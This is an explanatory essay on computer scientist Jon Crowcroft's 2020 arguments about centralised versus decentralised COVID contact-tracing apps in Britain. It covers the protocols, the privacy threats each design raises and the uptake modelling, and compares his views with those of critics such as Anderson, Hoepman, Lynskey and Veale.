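# Jon Crowcroft in the 2020 debate over centralised and decentralised COVID contact tracing

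## What were the two designs, and what did Crowcroft bring to the debate?

Jon Crowcroft is a computer networking researcher who has been Marconi Professor of Communications Systems at the University of Cambridge since October 2001, according to the university's *Jon Crowcroft* page. In the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, he commented on a personal blog about contact-tracing apps, which record nearby phones so that users can be warned if someone they were near turns out to be infected. Britain was then debating where to match infected users with their contacts. In a centralised design, an infected user uploads the list of phones encountered, and a health-service server decides whom to warn. In a decentralised design, an infected user uploads only keys to their own phone's codes, and every other phone checks for a match itself.

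Crowcroft defended aspects of both designs in his 2020 blog posts. In April he praised the privacy of the Google/Apple system, an exposure-notification service that the two companies were building into Android and iOS and that supports only decentralised apps. In May he argued for the centralised app of NHSX, the digital unit of England's health service. In July, after the UK had dropped that app, he defended both the reasons for centralising and the privacy of decentralised apps. All of these posts reflect his interest in measuring how people actually meet, which began long before the pandemic.

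### FluPhone

The Royal Society's *Professor Jon Crowcroft FREng FRS* page credits Crowcroft with founding opportunistic networking, in which devices use current information about their connections to choose a route for data. When the devices are phones that people carry, the connections depend on who meets whom. Eiko Yoneki, the Cambridge colleague who built FluPhone, described its origins in 2020 in the University of Cambridge's *FluPhone Project*. In 2007 the Cambridge group was designing a way for phones to pass data along without the internet, and began recording encounters over Bluetooth to see how people's movements would carry the data. Around the same time, epidemiologists who modelled SARS and other diseases approached the group because they needed more real-world contact data. This led to FluPhone, which ran from about 2009 to 2011 with Crowcroft and Yoneki as co-principal investigators.

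A volunteer registered on a website and installed a small Java program. It periodically searched for nearby Bluetooth devices, logged which ones it found and how often, asked about flu symptoms, and sent everything to a university server, at roughly 1.5 megabytes a day. A second function simulated infections, called "virtual diseases", that passed between volunteers' phones when their owners met. Crowcroft told the University of Cambridge at the time that the system could find people who carried flu without symptoms, because "they show up by virtue of the contacts who develop the disease". That inference requires many people's encounter records to be collected in one place.

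FluPhone struggled to recruit participants. According to the project's page, the pilot ran in the Computer Laboratory in April and May 2010, and the university-wide study ran in May and June. The team advertised through department and college secretaries, bulletin boards, student societies, Facebook and Twitter, and offered a £5 top-up to pay-as-you-go users and a prize draw for a £500 smartphone. Knight, in *Phones could track the spread of Covid-19. Is it a good idea?*, put the take-up at fewer than 1 per cent of people in Cambridge, or fewer than 1,200 in a city of about 120,000. Yoneki blamed the timing outside term, the absence of flu from the news, data charges, and phones that could not run the software. The Bluetooth range of about five metres was also too coarse for flu, and the team later turned to radio tags. FluPhone showed that ordinary phones could log encounters, but it gave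 little reason to think that the public would volunteer.

FluPhone also never warned anyone of a real infection. In an undated University of Cambridge account of the ethics review, Crowcroft recalls two goals, which were to fit a model of the epidemic to real encounters and to tell users which people and places to avoid. The medical ethics board liked the first but refused the second, fearing that vigilantes would act on the warnings in a deadly outbreak, so the team removed the warning function. Knight's article describes FluPhone as an app that would let you know if a lunch companion later fell ill. Crowcroft's account is better evidence because it is first-hand, and the confusion may come from the alerts in the virtual-disease game. The board's other conditions included encryption, access for only two named researchers, and deletion of the data at the end. Crowcroft also says the board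 barred data from minors, but the published terms admitted anyone over 12, with parental consent for those under 16.

Crowcroft came to the 2020 debate with experience of measuring epidemics using pseudonymous records kept on a central server under strict access rules, but he had not run a warning service.

### The post of 21 March 2020

Two days before Britain's lockdown, Crowcroft published *epidemics and human contact statistics* (2020). It starts from the standard SIR model, which sorts a population into people who are susceptible, infectious or recovered, and from R0, the number of people each infected person infects. Crowcroft objects that simple versions treat all of these as population averages. The group had earlier measured how long encounters last and how much time passes between them. Both followed power laws, meaning that the share of values larger than some x falls roughly as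 x raised to a negative power, so very large values are far more common than under a bell curve. Contacts were also clustered by family, friendship and work.

Suppose ten infected people cause twenty new infections, an average of two each. If each of them infects two people, stopping any one person's contacts prevents a tenth of the spread. With the same average, one person could instead cause all twenty infections. Stopping that person's contacts would then end the outbreak, while stopping anyone else's would do nothing. Crowcroft concluded that some small interventions can work very well while others have to be drastic, and that distancing should especially target people who have many contacts or who link different groups. He also concluded that authorities need "continuous, and continuously more accurate, measurement" to adapt.

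The post doesn't propose a central database, and it even compliments developers in Singapore on an app with good privacy properties. But somebody has to gather the measurements, and an app that keeps every encounter on its owner's phone gathers very little. The post helps explain Crowcroft's later sympathy for the NHSX design.

### How a phone detects a contact

The 2020 apps used Bluetooth Low Energy (BLE), a short-range radio, to detect nearby phones. Each phone broadcast a code and recorded the codes it received. The code had to change from time to time, because a fixed one would have let anyone with a few receivers track the phone.

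Phones estimate distance from signal strength. The sender includes its transmission power, the receiver measures the power that arrives, and a bigger loss suggests a greater distance. The estimate is rough because phone models differ and a body in between weakens the signal. The *COVID-19 Digital Contact Tracing UK Timeline* from PETRAS, a British research centre on the security of connected devices, lists a Trinity College Dublin preprint of 6 May 2020 which found that accurate proximity detection by this method was likely to be challenging. Duration also counts, and Crowcroft's rule of thumb was less than two metres apart for about 15 minutes, which excludes people who only pass in the street.

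### One encounter, centralised

Suppose two strangers, A and B, sit together on a train for half an hour, and A falls ill three days later. In *High level privacy and security design for NHS COVID-19 Contact Tracing App* (2020), written while the NHSX app was in development, Ian Levy, technical director of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), described what the app would do.

When A installs the app, the server gives the phone a random permanent number and a secret key, and A enters the first part of a postcode. Every 24 hours the phone makes a new broadcast code by encrypting the permanent number, the code's start and end dates, and a country code. It does this by key agreement, creating a key pair for the day and combining the day's private key with the server's public key to get a shared secret, Z. The phone encrypts the data with a key derived from Z and includes the day's public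 key in the broadcast. The server can combine that public key with its own private key to get the same Z and decrypt the code, but B's phone cannot because it lacks the server's private key.

On the train, the two phones connect and exchange codes, transmission power and time. Each samples the other's signal every eight seconds until the connection drops, then stores the readings under the other's code. So far the records exist only on the two phones, where they expire after 28 days.

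Then A develops a cough, answers the app's questions about symptoms, and agrees to upload the log. A doesn't need a test, because the system acts on a self-report of symptoms. The log contains B's code and the codes of all the other phones that A's phone has detected in four weeks. The server decrypts each code to recover the permanent number it contains, corrects the signal readings for the model of phone, and scores every encounter for risk. If the train journey scores high enough, the server sends B a warning, though staff check some batches first.

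The health service now knows that the phone with A's number reported symptoms, and in which postal district. It also knows which other numbers that phone came near, when, for how long and at roughly what distance. B's number is in that record even though B reported nothing. As uploads accumulate, they form a contact graph, a record of which phones came near each other, which can be used to study chains of infection. This is possible because each phone's permanent number links the codes it used on different days. Levy judged that the data was then too thin for re-identification, which means working out who someone is from data without names, but that the danger would come as more data was added.

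Levy liked the daily code because it let a phone count the people its owner had been close to that day without outside help. But receivers posing as the app could recognise the same phone repeatedly during those 24 hours.

### The same encounter, decentralised

The leading alternative was DP-3T, an academic protocol that Troncoso, Payer and colleagues (2020), in *Decentralized Privacy-Preserving Proximity Tracing*, published in several versions. In its simplest form A's phone needs no number from a server. It holds a secret key for each day t and computes the next day's from it with a one-way function, H:

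SK(t+1) = H(SK(t))

Anyone who has Monday's key can calculate Tuesday's from it, but not Sunday's. The phone generates a batch of short-lived codes from each day's key and broadcasts them in turn. B's phone stores the codes it receives on the train, along with the duration and what *Digital Contact Tracing Service* (2020) calls a "coarse time indication", which in practice is the date.

Here the process starts only when A tests positive, not when A develops a cough. *A Survey of COVID-19 Contact Tracing Apps* (2020) explains that health officials then decide from what date A could have infected others. A's phone uploads the key for that date. Every phone with the app downloads the key, regenerates A's codes from that date on, and looks for them in its own log. B's phone finds the codes from the train, calculates a risk score, and warns B if the score passes a threshold.

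The health service already knew about A's test. Its server holds a key belonging to some infected person but no record of encounters, and the service doesn't learn about B unless B gets in touch. The privacy risk falls on A. *A Privacy-Preserving Solution for Proximity Tracing Avoiding Identifier Exchanging* (2020) points out that once the key is public, anyone can calculate the codes that A's phone used from that day. Someone who had placed receivers around a neighbourhood could therefore trace A's movements through it. Troncoso and colleagues offered a second version that breaks the link between A's codes but requires everyone to download more data.

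*SpreadMeNot* (2020) calls the Google/Apple system "very similar to DP-3T". In the original specification, the phone uses a key made at set-up to derive daily keys, and uses those to derive the 16-byte codes it broadcasts.

A hands over other people's codes in the centralised design and A's own codes in the decentralised one, and only the centralised design produces a contact graph. Troncoso and colleagues regarded the lack of a graph in their system as a virtue, and listed detecting hotspots and supporting epidemiological research among the things it did not attempt. Sharing data for research had been a secondary purpose of DP-3T until the version of 25 May, and so it still was when Crowcroft compared the designs in April and early May. In an undated slide deck, *C-19 Tracker/Tracer Apps*, Crowcroft notes that an app can warn and trace with the data kept on the phone, and lists separately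 what logging the data to the NHS would add.

### From March to the Isle of Wight

The government signed its first app contract about three weeks before DP-3T appeared and a month before Google and Apple announced anything. Most of these dates come from PETRAS.

- 7 March 2020: the government was by now assembling a team to build an app, Kendall (2026) recalls, after researchers in Christophe Fraser's group at Oxford proposed the idea.
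- 11 March: Go Pivotal (UK) won a £500,000 contract to develop it.
- 18 March: NHSX said publicly that it was looking at apps.
- 21 March: a group of "responsible technologists" published an open letter urging NHSX to follow best ethical practice. Crowcroft's post on contact statistics came out the same day.
- 3 April: the DP-3T group released its protocol.
- 10 April: Apple and Google announced their joint system, and Crowcroft posted a first assessment.
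- 11 April: a member of the DP-3T group told NHSX and other public bodies by email that the companies' system appeared to break the NHS design, which would need a rewrite.
- 12 April: the Health Secretary, Matt Hancock, announced the NHS app, with self-reported symptoms as the trigger.
- 16 April: researchers modelling for NHSX estimated that the app could suppress the epidemic if 80 per cent of smartphone users, or 56 per cent of the population, ran it.
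- 17 April: the European Parliament endorsed decentralised apps.
- 23 April: NHSX tried the app at RAF Leeming, with 300 personnel and their families acting out a shopping trip.
- 24 April: the app's own Ethics Advisory Board cautioned Hancock against going ahead without widespread testing.
- 28 April: Matthew Gould, the head of NHSX, said that the app could be ready within three weeks, after a trial in a small area, as reported in Medical Xpress' *UK develops virus contact-tracing app despite privacy fears* (2020).
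- 29 April: 177 security and privacy researchers called on NHSX to publish its data protection assessment at once. Apple and Google gave developers a first version of their system.
- 4 May: the NCSC published Levy's paper on its website. Gould, asked by a parliamentary committee whether NHSX could change to a decentralised design, replied that "if we need to shift then we will".
- 5 May: Crowcroft published his arguments for the centralised app.
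- 6 May: NHSX released the source code and the data protection assessment.
- 7 May: everyone on the Isle of Wight got access to the app, in its first public trial.

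## What did Crowcroft say about the Google/Apple design in April 2020?

On 10 April 2020, the day Apple and Google announced their system, Crowcroft published *Some DP-3T & Apple/Google contact tracer abuse questions* (2020). He amended it over the next few days as details of the NHS app came out. He thought the companies' system was a good technical fit for the newer privacy-preserving apps. It reminded him a little of an earlier privacy fix to wifi, which stopped eavesdroppers from working out where people had been from the list of networks their phones searched for. Most of the post is about how someone might still abuse contact tracing.

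### The protest scenario

Crowcroft described a scenario in which the police want to know who was at a protest with a certain person. They force that person into the equivalent of a positive test, which sets off warnings on phones that were nearby. They then make suspects reveal whether they have had a warning. Anyone who has was probably near the first person.

Crowcroft found this "pretty complicated and far fetched". The system gives no location or precise time, so a warning might come from a shared bus ride on the day of the protest. Phones may log their location separately, but he doubted a warning would add much to such a log. Protesters could also switch the service off, or not check for warnings later, though he wondered whether the police would treat that as evidence too. The police would also have to coerce everyone who might have been there, and he didn't see how they could do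 that without people noticing when there were perhaps 20 million users.

These objections work better for a crowd of strangers than for a short list of suspects. Jaap-Henk Hoepman, a Dutch computer scientist, wrote two critical blog posts that same April and later turned them into a paper, *A Critique of the Google Apple Exposure Notification (GAEN) Framework* (Hoepman, 2021). He points out that police could report a murder victim's phone as infected to see who had been close to it, and that the same trick could expose a journalist's source. If only five officials had seen a leaked document, investigators would need to check only five phones, and knowing the day of contact might be enough. Hoepman also rejects the idea that location logs already reveal this, because Bluetooth detects physical contact much more reliably than GPS or phone masts do.

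Other specialists took coercion seriously too. Gangavarapu, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *Target Privacy Threat Modeling for COVID-19 Exposure Notification Systems*, listed authorities, employers and assailants who might force a user to show the app's status, as well as subpoenas for the data on the phone. Troncoso and colleagues included a state agency with subpoena powers among DP-3T's possible attackers, but because their server holds no contacts, the agency would have to get them from individual phones. Contact data was easier to obtain from centralised apps. Hoepman reports that Singapore let its police use contact-tracing data in criminal investigations, and he accepts that one could see this as an argument for the Google/Apple approach.

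Crowcroft's post didn't discuss the more ordinary risk that a private snooper could identify someone who really was infected. Two days earlier, the cryptographer Serge Vaudenay had argued in *Analysis of DP3T* (2020) that the protocol might expose sick people who reported their infection. The snooper would keep a diary of the people they met, alter the app to save exact times, and compare the two when a match appeared. Troncoso and colleagues thought this mainly endangered people who share a routine with the snooper, such as passengers on the same daily bus. Friends would probably tell the snooper about their infection anyway, and passing strangers would be hard to name.

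### Employers and test certificates

Crowcroft was less sure about employers. An upload needed a positive test and the health authority's approval, so he saw "a strong temptation" to put test certificates into the same app. Employers, especially in healthcare, might then demand proof of a clear test, much as schools demand criminal-record checks. They might also treat ignoring a warning as a breach of contract. He asked, "Is commerce going to coerce?" and tentatively answered that people in caring jobs would want to get tested and return to work safely, so their incentives were aligned with their employers'.

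That depends on being able to get a test and to afford to stay at home. Ross Anderson, a Cambridge security researcher whom the NHS was consulting about its app, wrote that only hospital patients and VIPs could get tested in Britain at the time. His account appeared on 12 April in *Contact Tracing in the Real World*, a post on the Cambridge security group's blog, Light Blue Touchpaper. *The Fallibility of Contact-Tracing Apps* (2020) also disputes the assumption that people who receive warnings can get tested and isolate safely. *How Apple and Google will cure COVID-19*, a blog post of 11 April 2020, predicted that governments would let people return to work only if they opted in. That would make even a legally voluntary app compulsory in practice for anyone who needed the wages.

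In May, Crowcroft helped design a certificate of this kind, separate from any tracing app. *SecureABC*, which he wrote with Hicks, Maple and David Butler (2020), proposed that a healthcare provider sign a certificate containing the holder's name, photograph and an expiry date. A bus company, for example, could check the signature without the provider learning that anyone had used the certificate. The four warned that certificates could lead to discrimination, encourage people to get infected on purpose, and give governments an opening for further surveillance. They concluded that their own principles probably ruled out the obvious use, keeping people without antibodies off public transport. One alternative was to check certificates but let everyone board, and use the results to decide where to clean and test.

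### False reports and fake contacts

The planned NHS app would act on self-reports, so Crowcroft also considered people who report symptoms falsely. In his terms, a self-report set off a yellow alert and a positive test a red one. He passed on a colleague's suggestion for an "amber alert" in between. If the NHS's 111 phone line advised a caller to self-isolate, it would also give the caller a code to enter in the app. This would deter pranksters because 111 could identify the caller. Crowcroft worried less about honest mistakes. He argued that even if false alarms were five times as common as real symptoms, far fewer people would be isolating than the 65 million then stuck indoors.

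Crowcroft dismissed the concern about trolling: "This I don't buy." Under his rule of two metres for 15 minutes, a troll would have to linger beside each victim, and people would notice. But a troll could target people he already spends time with. Anderson imagined "little Johnny" reporting symptoms to get the whole school sent home, and Johnny would already have spent hours beside his classmates. The amber code handles this case much better than the two-metre rule does. The Google/Apple system was less exposed to this prank because it was meant to require a confirmed diagnosis.

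Radio equipment can also defeat the two-metre rule. Troncoso and colleagues conceded that in any practical Bluetooth system, an attacker with a powerful transmitter could make distant phones record a close contact. To set off warnings, the attacker would have to test positive or, for example, bribe an infected person to present the attacker's phone as their own. In June, researchers at three German universities showed in *Mind the GAP* (2020) that they could relay codes between places and create fake contacts in the Google/Apple design. According to *Bluetooth-based COVID-19 Proximity Tracing Proposals* (2020), they linked phones 40 kilometres apart on a fairly low budget. These findings don't show that such attacks were common, but Crowcroft's reason for dismissing them was wrong. By July he was calling troll-like behaviour "fairly common".

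### Manual tracing as the baseline

On 20 April Crowcroft answered the critics, without naming them, in *ethics, policy, regulation and contact tracing apps* (2020). The debate already covered more than contact tracing. On the same day, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Exit through the App Store* (2020) reviewed whether Britain should use symptom trackers, tracing apps and immunity certificates to leave lockdown.

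Crowcroft told the ethicists to find out how manual tracing works before they criticised an app. A tracer asks a patient, who has just tested positive and is probably stressed, to name recent contacts. The patient forgets some and wrongly remembers others, and the tracer keeps a log. He argued that an app has to do at least as well, just as a new medical treatment has to be at least as good as the old one, and that being faster would count in its favour. He wanted the app as an addition to manual tracing, and he denied that anyone meant it to replace testing, vaccines or protective equipment. He judged that, on privacy, the Google/Apple design was "largely better at protecting people than manual tracing can be".

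The comparison is fair, and there is a good case for adding an app. *Adherence and Association of Digital Proximity Tracing App Notifications*, a study of a Zurich cohort, notes that manual tracing is slow and labour-intensive, and misses brief or chance encounters that patients don't remember. Anderson agreed that manual tracing isn't anonymous, since doctors must report COVID-19 cases to the authorities.

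But a human tracer can use judgement. Anderson pointed out that Bluetooth passes through plasterboard, so an app would flag people in the next room. Better distance estimates wouldn't fix this, because those people are close by, but a tracer could ask whether they were in the same room. A relative of Anderson's also said that a call from a health officer was "one thing", but she would refuse to run an app that told her to isolate for 14 days because of someone it wouldn't name. By Crowcroft's test, the app did better than a tracer on privacy, speed and memory, but worse on judgement and perhaps on persuasion.

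### Mission creep and the operating system

Crowcroft accepted that a tracing system might outlive its purpose. He proposed a mixture of technical, regulatory and legal limits, including "sunsetting", or fixing in advance when the system must end. He said that people who run clinical trials already knew how to do this, and that technology ethicists should read their protocols. He added that Google and Apple hadn't set out to spoil the earlier centralised apps, and that their interface offered "a more ethical way forward". IAPP's *Tech solutionism*, an article for privacy professionals, reports that the UK's data protection regulator also found that the framework followed the principles of privacy by design, but argues that this isn't enough.

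Anderson recognised "the overwhelming force of the public-health arguments for a centralised system", but in 25 years he had seen the NHS build bad systems and repeatedly break its privacy promises. He feared that Britain might never get rid of a large store of lightly anonymised data. He preferred contact tracing to be done openly under emergency powers, because he thought intrusive systems would be more likely to outlast the pandemic if people could point to some privacy features in them.

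He also thought decentralised systems were too hard to update, because health officials might need to change settings weekly or even daily on 169 types of phone. This was only partly right. In DP-3T, phones download new risk settings from the health authority. The Google/Apple system lets app developers adjust the weights in the risk score, but they can't change the underlying system.

Hoepman's critique concerns that underlying system. Deleting an ordinary app also deletes its tracing code. Google and Apple put theirs in the operating system, where users can switch it off but generally can't remove it. Hoepman calls this a "dormant functionality for mass surveillance". He also argues that an approved app could make the design centralised again by sending the result of the phone's local matching to a server without asking the user. Limits on how often an app can check for matches make this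 harder to exploit, and Google and Apple can refuse to approve such an app, but the public then depends on the two companies to keep enforcing their rules. A speaker at an October panel made a similar complaint about closed-source operating systems, in slides published by the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2020).

Sunset clauses would work better on the apps than on the platform Crowcroft was praising. Parliament could order the NHS to withdraw an app and wipe its server, but Google and Apple's code would stay on the phones unless the companies removed it. In his later slides, Crowcroft answered the fear of future surveillance by citing GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and Britain's Investigatory Powers Act, which also authorises surveillance. Still, the Google/Apple system was off by default, and Hoepman was describing only what someone could do with it.

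### How many people have to use it?

In the 10 April post Crowcroft also rejected the claim that an app is useless unless a large part of the population runs it. He argued that its usefulness depends on how many of an infected person's friends, family and colleagues have it, and that any reduction in spread helps.

People usually repeated an uptake figure of 60 per cent, which rounded up the 56 per cent estimated by NHSX's modellers at Oxford. That estimate also assumed other measures, such as shielding people over 70. But Oxford University's *Digital contact tracing can slow or even stop coronavirus transmission* (2020) also predicted fewer cases and deaths at lower uptake, so Crowcroft was right that 60 per cent wasn't a minimum. It may not have been achievable either. In his second post, he estimated that 75 to 80 per cent of people had smartphones and that perhaps 60 to 75 per cent of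 those phones could run the app. By those estimates, only 45 to 60 per cent of people could have used it.

An app detects an encounter only if both people have it. If a share p of the population runs the app and users are scattered at random, both people have it in p × p of encounters. At 60 per cent uptake the app covers 36 per cent of encounters, at 20 per cent it covers 4 per cent, and at 10 per cent it covers 1 per cent. This supports Anderson's view that an app wouldn't be much use if uptake stayed at 10 to 15 per cent, as in Singapore. Anderson also saw little incentive for people to install a voluntary app.

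But users aren't scattered at random. Burgio, Steinegger and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of homophily on digital proximity tracing*, cite Swiss data in which about 20 per cent of the population used the app, but about 70 per cent of users' contacts did. The app then covers 0.2 × 0.7, or 14 per cent of encounters, instead of 4 per cent. An infected user can warn 70 per cent of their contacts instead of 20 per cent, which is the effect Crowcroft described.

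The effect on the epidemic is smaller than this suggests. Burgio and colleagues assume that a user who catches the virus from another user gets warned in time and infects nobody. The number of people each case infects is then

R = (R0 / 2) × [1 − αT + √((1 − αT)² + 4α²T(1 − T))]

where R0 is the number without the app, T is the share of people using it, and α runs from 0, if users and non-users never meet, to 1, if they mix at random. With 20 per cent uptake and random mixing, R falls by about 3 per cent. With the Swiss clustering (α = 0.375) it falls by about 5 per cent. Clustering mostly helps users protect one another, while non-users go on infecting each other. Above two-thirds uptake, clustering makes R worse.

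Even so, small reductions compound. If each infected person infects 5 per cent fewer people, the tenth generation of infections is about 40 per cent smaller. Christophe Fraser, who led the Oxford modelling, had also expected little benefit at low uptake because of the "10% of 10%" problem, but he told MIT Technology Review that simulations showed a much larger benefit (interview quoted in *Links for 2020-06-06*, 2020). Linux Foundation Public Health (2020) cites a model by Fraser's group, based on data from Washington State, in which 15 per cent uptake cut infections by about 8 per cent and deaths by about 6 per cent.

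Clustering also leaves some people out. *The Fallibility of Contact-Tracing Apps* notes that the elderly and the poor were less likely to have a suitable phone and more likely to be at high risk from COVID-19. Lawfare reported that when Britain tested its second app, the Isle of Wight had three times as many downloads as Newham, a much more ethnically diverse London borough. A non-user whose friends are also non-users gets no warnings and only indirect protection.

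Crowcroft also wrote in the 20 April post that "a few percent" of the population would be enough for what he called the app's original purpose, measuring the epidemic. A small sample could show how often children infect adults, how many carriers have no symptoms, and how long immunity lasts. But the Google/Apple system, which he praised in the same post, wouldn't give researchers the record of encounters.

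## Why did Crowcroft argue for the centralised NHSX design?

On 5 May 2020, two days before everyone on the Isle of Wight got the NHSX app, Crowcroft published *Arguments for NHSX centralised approach to contact tracing*. He defended the app's use of Bluetooth and listed what a health service could do if it held the contact records itself. It could retune the app after false alarms, improve the symptom questions, spot hotspots and let epidemiologists study the contact graph, all of which he called "nigh on impossible" with decentralised apps. The health service could also withdraw mistaken warnings and warn the contacts of contacts, which he thought decentralised apps would find hard. He invited supporters of decentralised apps to explain how they would do these things.

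The next day Orla Lynskey of the London School of Economics and Michael Veale, a University College London law lecturer and co-author of DP-3T, sent *Supplementary Written Evidence* (2020) to Parliament's human rights committee. It discussed many of the same issues as Crowcroft, though it wasn't a reply to him.

### Learning from false alarms

Crowcroft wrote that NHSX's measure of a contact was largely the one FluPhone had used, and that, like any Bluetooth measure, it might need adapting. To adapt it, the health service has to know what the app gets wrong.

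Suppose a server logs encounters with 1,000 people and warns 200 of them. Later, 20 of the 200 fall ill, and so do 40 of the 800 it didn't warn. The app is missing twice as many infections as it catches, so its threshold may be too strict. The operators of a decentralised service would learn of the 20 only if those people came forward, and the records of the other 800 encounters would stay on the phones. Crowcroft added that a server could use facts about the contacts themselves to calculate their risk.

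Sending out a correction is easy in either design, since DP-3T phones download their settings from the health authority. Working out what to correct is harder. The DP-3T team wrote on its project page that it had set cautious thresholds to limit false alarms and would change them as calibration improved. But that calibration concerned how different phone models measure signals, and couldn't show whether the people who got warnings were infected.

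Crowcroft partly answered his own challenge on 22 July, in a post on the privacy of decentralised apps. A health service could count the people who test positive after a warning and ask them for their phones' signal readings. He expected this to take longer than analysing central logs but to work eventually. It would probably work less well for missed infections, because people who get no warning have less reason to come forward.

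The centralised app also had a problem, because it relied on self-reports. Without tests, the server would be checking self-reports against other self-reports. These would include some people who had coughs but not COVID-19, and would miss infected people without symptoms.

Crowcroft wanted to assess the symptom questions using a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which shows how many true cases a set of questions catches, and how many healthy people it wrongly flags, as the cut-off changes. If asking about loss of smell catches many more cases and adds few false alarms, the question belongs in the app. But this analysis needs only symptom answers and test results, not a record of who met whom. In his 9 July post, *update on centralised v. decentralised contact tracing apps*, Crowcroft himself credited separate symptom-reporting apps such as ZOE with identifying which symptoms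 matter.

### Hotspots and the contact graph

Crowcroft also wanted to detect superspreader events in close to real time. Suppose twelve people report symptoms in one week, and their logs all show one another's phones on the same Saturday evening. A central server could link these cases to a single event. In a decentralised system, phones could warn their owners, but nobody would see the pattern. This matters if a few people or gatherings cause much of the spread, as Crowcroft had argued in March.

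Troncoso and colleagues had left hotspot detection out of DP-3T because they didn't want to collect location data. This only partly answers Crowcroft's argument, because the hotspots he had in mind could show up as clusters in the contact graph without location data. In July Crowcroft accepted that symptom apps could map hotspots over time, though such an app would be more likely to reveal a badly affected town than a particular party.

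Crowcroft expected readers to object most to letting epidemiologists run models on the graph, writing "this is where you might baulk". He replied that the data would stay where it was, unpublished, and that researchers would use it to update their models.

The decentralised side changed its position on data for research during May. *Demystifying COVID-19 digital contact tracing* (2020) lists helping epidemiologists analyse the spread as one of DP-3T's two main objectives. In the early versions users could choose to share data with researchers, but *Digital Contact Tracing Service* notes that the shared data excluded locations and precise times. Vaudenay understood the first version to allow sharing only after an alert. On that reading, researchers would have had data from volunteers who got warnings, but no comparable data from people who didn't.

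On 6 May Lynskey and Veale told the committee that decentralised systems could supply epidemiologists with data. But Troncoso and colleagues, including Veale, dropped data sharing for research on 25 May because they thought it was the wrong time to combine an untested technology with new epidemiological research. Adding the data would also have invalidated their privacy analysis, so they planned to study the question separately.

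They also doubted how much the data could show. Proximity records can't establish who infected whom, or detect infection from surfaces or from virus lingering in the air. A central graph has the same limits, so it would have given Crowcroft's epidemiologists a useful record of who met whom, but not of how the virus spread.

### Withdrawing warnings and tracing further

One false report of symptoms can lead to others. For example, someone with an ordinary cough sets off warnings to ten people, some of whom become anxious and report symptoms too. Crowcroft said that staff from the manual tracing teams could stop such a cascade by deciding that the original report was no problem and revoking the warnings.

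Lynskey and Veale said that decentralised apps could also revoke warnings, but didn't explain how. The server could, for example, publish a cancellation of the key, and each phone would then recalculate its owner's risk. Requiring a positive test for uploads would also leave fewer mistakes to correct. Troncoso and colleagues strongly advised health authorities to authorise uploads, but acknowledged that some might rely on self-reports.

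Centralised designs also made some malicious warnings easier to trigger. In all but one of the centralised designs that Troncoso and colleagues examined, an infected user could add a victim's codes to the log before uploading it. The exception was DESIRE, in which the two phones had to exchange signals first. Their comparison didn't include NHSX's design, but if an app accepted self-reports, the attacker wouldn't have needed to be infected.

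The last benefit Crowcroft saw in the centralised design was that it could warn contacts of contacts, which he thought would help in small, fast outbreaks. If A infects B, B may infect C before B feels ill. Lynskey and Veale said decentralised apps could also give these warnings, and *Digital Contact Tracing Service* includes them in a decentralised design.

NHSX's server couldn't simply have looked up B's contact C, either. A's uploaded log listed B's phone but not the other phones that B's phone had detected. Those records stayed on B's phone until B uploaded them, so the server would usually have needed B's log before B had reported any symptoms. Tracing contacts of contacts was a weaker argument for centralising than retuning or spotting superspreader events.

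### How private was the central record?

Crowcroft responded briefly to privacy concerns, saying that neither the phones nor the server would hold location data. He said hackers would have to break in, and asked how they would do it. Any who succeeded might partly re-identify some people's contacts, but the threat would last only 30 days if NHSX deleted the data "as claimed".

Troncoso and colleagues considered the central social graph a serious danger because such data is easy to re-identify. A person who regularly meets three flatmates, eleven colleagues and a Thursday choir may have a pattern of contacts that nobody else shares. Someone with another social graph that includes names could match the two and identify that person. The central graph would also grow with every upload.

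The record also included some location data, since users entered the first part of their postcode. Lynskey and Veale gave the example of someone who travels from Southampton to Canterbury to Edinburgh in one day. The postcodes of that person's contacts could be enough to identify the traveller.

The promise of deletion was doubtful too. NHSX's Matthew Gould had told the committee on 4 May that uploaded data "becomes enmeshed in wider data" and is tricky to delete. Lynskey and Veale replied that because the server held each phone's permanent number, it should be able to find that phone's records. Gould was discussing deletion requests, not scheduled deletion, but his answer gave users little reason to rely on deletion after 30 days. Veale's later *Analysis of the NHSX Contact Tracing App* found that NHSX had given no legal basis for refusing all deletion requests. It also objected that NHSX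 called the data anonymous, and that other people's uploads could reveal a user's social life without that user's permission.

Crowcroft was mainly worried about hackers, while Lynskey and Veale were also worried about the organisation running the server. Re-identifying people was a crime only without the data controller's consent, so NHSX could have authorised it. The stated purposes of helping the NHS, public health and research were too vague to prevent new uses. The health bodies could also share the data, and their role as controllers did not stop them from giving it to the Home Office for immigration enforcement.

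In July Crowcroft argued that studying the contact graph served the same primary purpose as sending warnings, and required no change to the app. But leaving the app unchanged also makes mission creep easier, because officials could start using the records in a new way without users seeing any difference on their phones.

In *Privacy-preserving contact tracing probably isn't*, the Australian security researcher Teague (2020) called the central database the design's main "bug/feature" because it enables epidemiology but someone could leak or abuse it. Teague thought that all Bluetooth tracing had serious privacy problems and that centralised designs were much worse. Australia also chose a centralised app, but passed a law against using its data for anything except contact tracing. A similar British law would have reduced the risk of mission creep, but also ruled out the epidemiological research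 that Crowcroft wanted.

The law firm Stevens & Bolton notes that the European Data Protection Board considered both centralised and decentralised designs viable with adequate security, although Lynskey and Veale quote the board as finding decentralisation more in line with collecting as little data as possible. Barristers at Matrix Chambers concluded that a centralised app would need "significantly greater justification" to be lawful, according to University College London's *Enabling privacy-preserving COVID-19 proximity tracing globally*, an account of Veale's influence. The benefits Crowcroft listed could have supplied part of that justification, but only where they really depended on a central record.

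### What a testing agency could infer

On 14 May Crowcroft argued in *Re-identifying your social network from contact trace&test decentralised apps* that decentralised apps could reveal contacts too. He saw no point in running an app unless people acted on its warnings by isolating and getting tested. Those who tested negative could then stop isolating. But the agency doing the tests would see who turned up. If a city had only one new case and a group of people soon came for tests, the agency could infer that they had met the infected person.

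Suppose A is the only new case in a town where ten people a day normally seek tests. After A's upload triggers warnings, fifteen people come. About five of them are probably A's contacts, so if the agency knows nothing else, each of the fifteen has a one-in-three chance of being a contact. If five people mention that the app warned them, the agency can be almost certain that those five are A's contacts.

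If twenty cases each have five different contacts who seek tests that day, the usual ten bring the total to 110 people. Most of them have met somebody infected, but each has only a 1 in 22 chance of being one of A's contacts. Crowcroft thought timing would still help the agency in a slightly larger outbreak. If cases were numerous and widespread, he said, contact tracing had failed anyway.

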